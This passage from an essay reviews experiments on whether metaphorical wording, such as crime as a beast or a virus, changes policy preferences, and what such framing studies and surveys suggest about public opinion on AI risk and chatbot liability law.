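These costs are serious only if people respond to the wording as well as to the facts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students how an invented city should reduce crime. All read the same statistics, but some read a description of crime as a wild beast preying on the city and others as a virus infecting it. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% in the virus group. The rest proposed social reform. With 455 usable answers, the true gap could plausibly be between 9 and 26 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 253 people, the two versions differed by a single word, and 71% of the beast group and 54% of the virus group proposed enforcement.

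Only 3% of the students and 7% of the second group said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence, so it seems to work by shaping how people interpret what they read next. The effect was also limited, since most people who read the virus metaphor still wanted enforcement. A later study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), found the effect again when people chose from a list of policies.

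Other researchers could not reproduce it. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version in which crime was simply a "problem", and ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The metaphor made no difference in their main analyses of any of them. The first three had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so for the last one they recruited enough to leave 1,026 usable answers. The share of people whose first choice was an enforcement measure was:

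| Word used for crime | People | Chose enforcement first |
|---|---|---|
| Beast | 358 | 53% |
| Virus | 339 | 55% |
| Problem | 329 | 56% |

These numbers make it unlikely that the beast metaphor added more than about five points over the virus metaphor, far less than the 17 or 18 in the original study. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after reading, reading about rising crime moved people towards enforcement, whichever metaphor they saw. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) then reported that opinion on crime had shifted since the pair's first studies, and that the metaphors still had an influence after accounting for the shift. The effect is probably real in some settings, but it depends so much on materials and timing that it's a weak basis for claims about how a phrase affects a whole country.

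Researchers studying messages about AI mostly change more than one word at a time. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophic risks from AI but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained greater. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. However, the headlines made different claims, so the experiments could not isolate the effect of wording.

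*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which people imagined working for a company whose most advanced model had feelings. The researchers varied whether safeguards were in place, and this accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in support for the project. The metaphor accounted for about 3% of the variation in the original crime experiment and close to none in the largest follow-up. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

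*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, while political ideology made no difference. This is only a correlation, and some people may call AI risky because they already want it regulated. People also make their own comparisons before hearing any from politicians, and members of the public quoted in *From tools to thieves* (2025) described AI as a wolf in sheep's clothing, a fairy godmother and the industrial revolution.

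On this evidence, calling AI risk "different in kind" probably shifts public opinion only slightly, if at all, unless the speaker also gives people a reason to believe it. A shift of a few percentage points could still matter where opinion is evenly divided.

The wording has much larger effects in law, where a rule can attach consequences to a category. Maas gives the example of chatbots and Section 230, which shields online services from some liability. A chatbot's developer may share that protection if a court treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for the same chatbot giving the same false and damaging answer if the court decides that it creates its own content.
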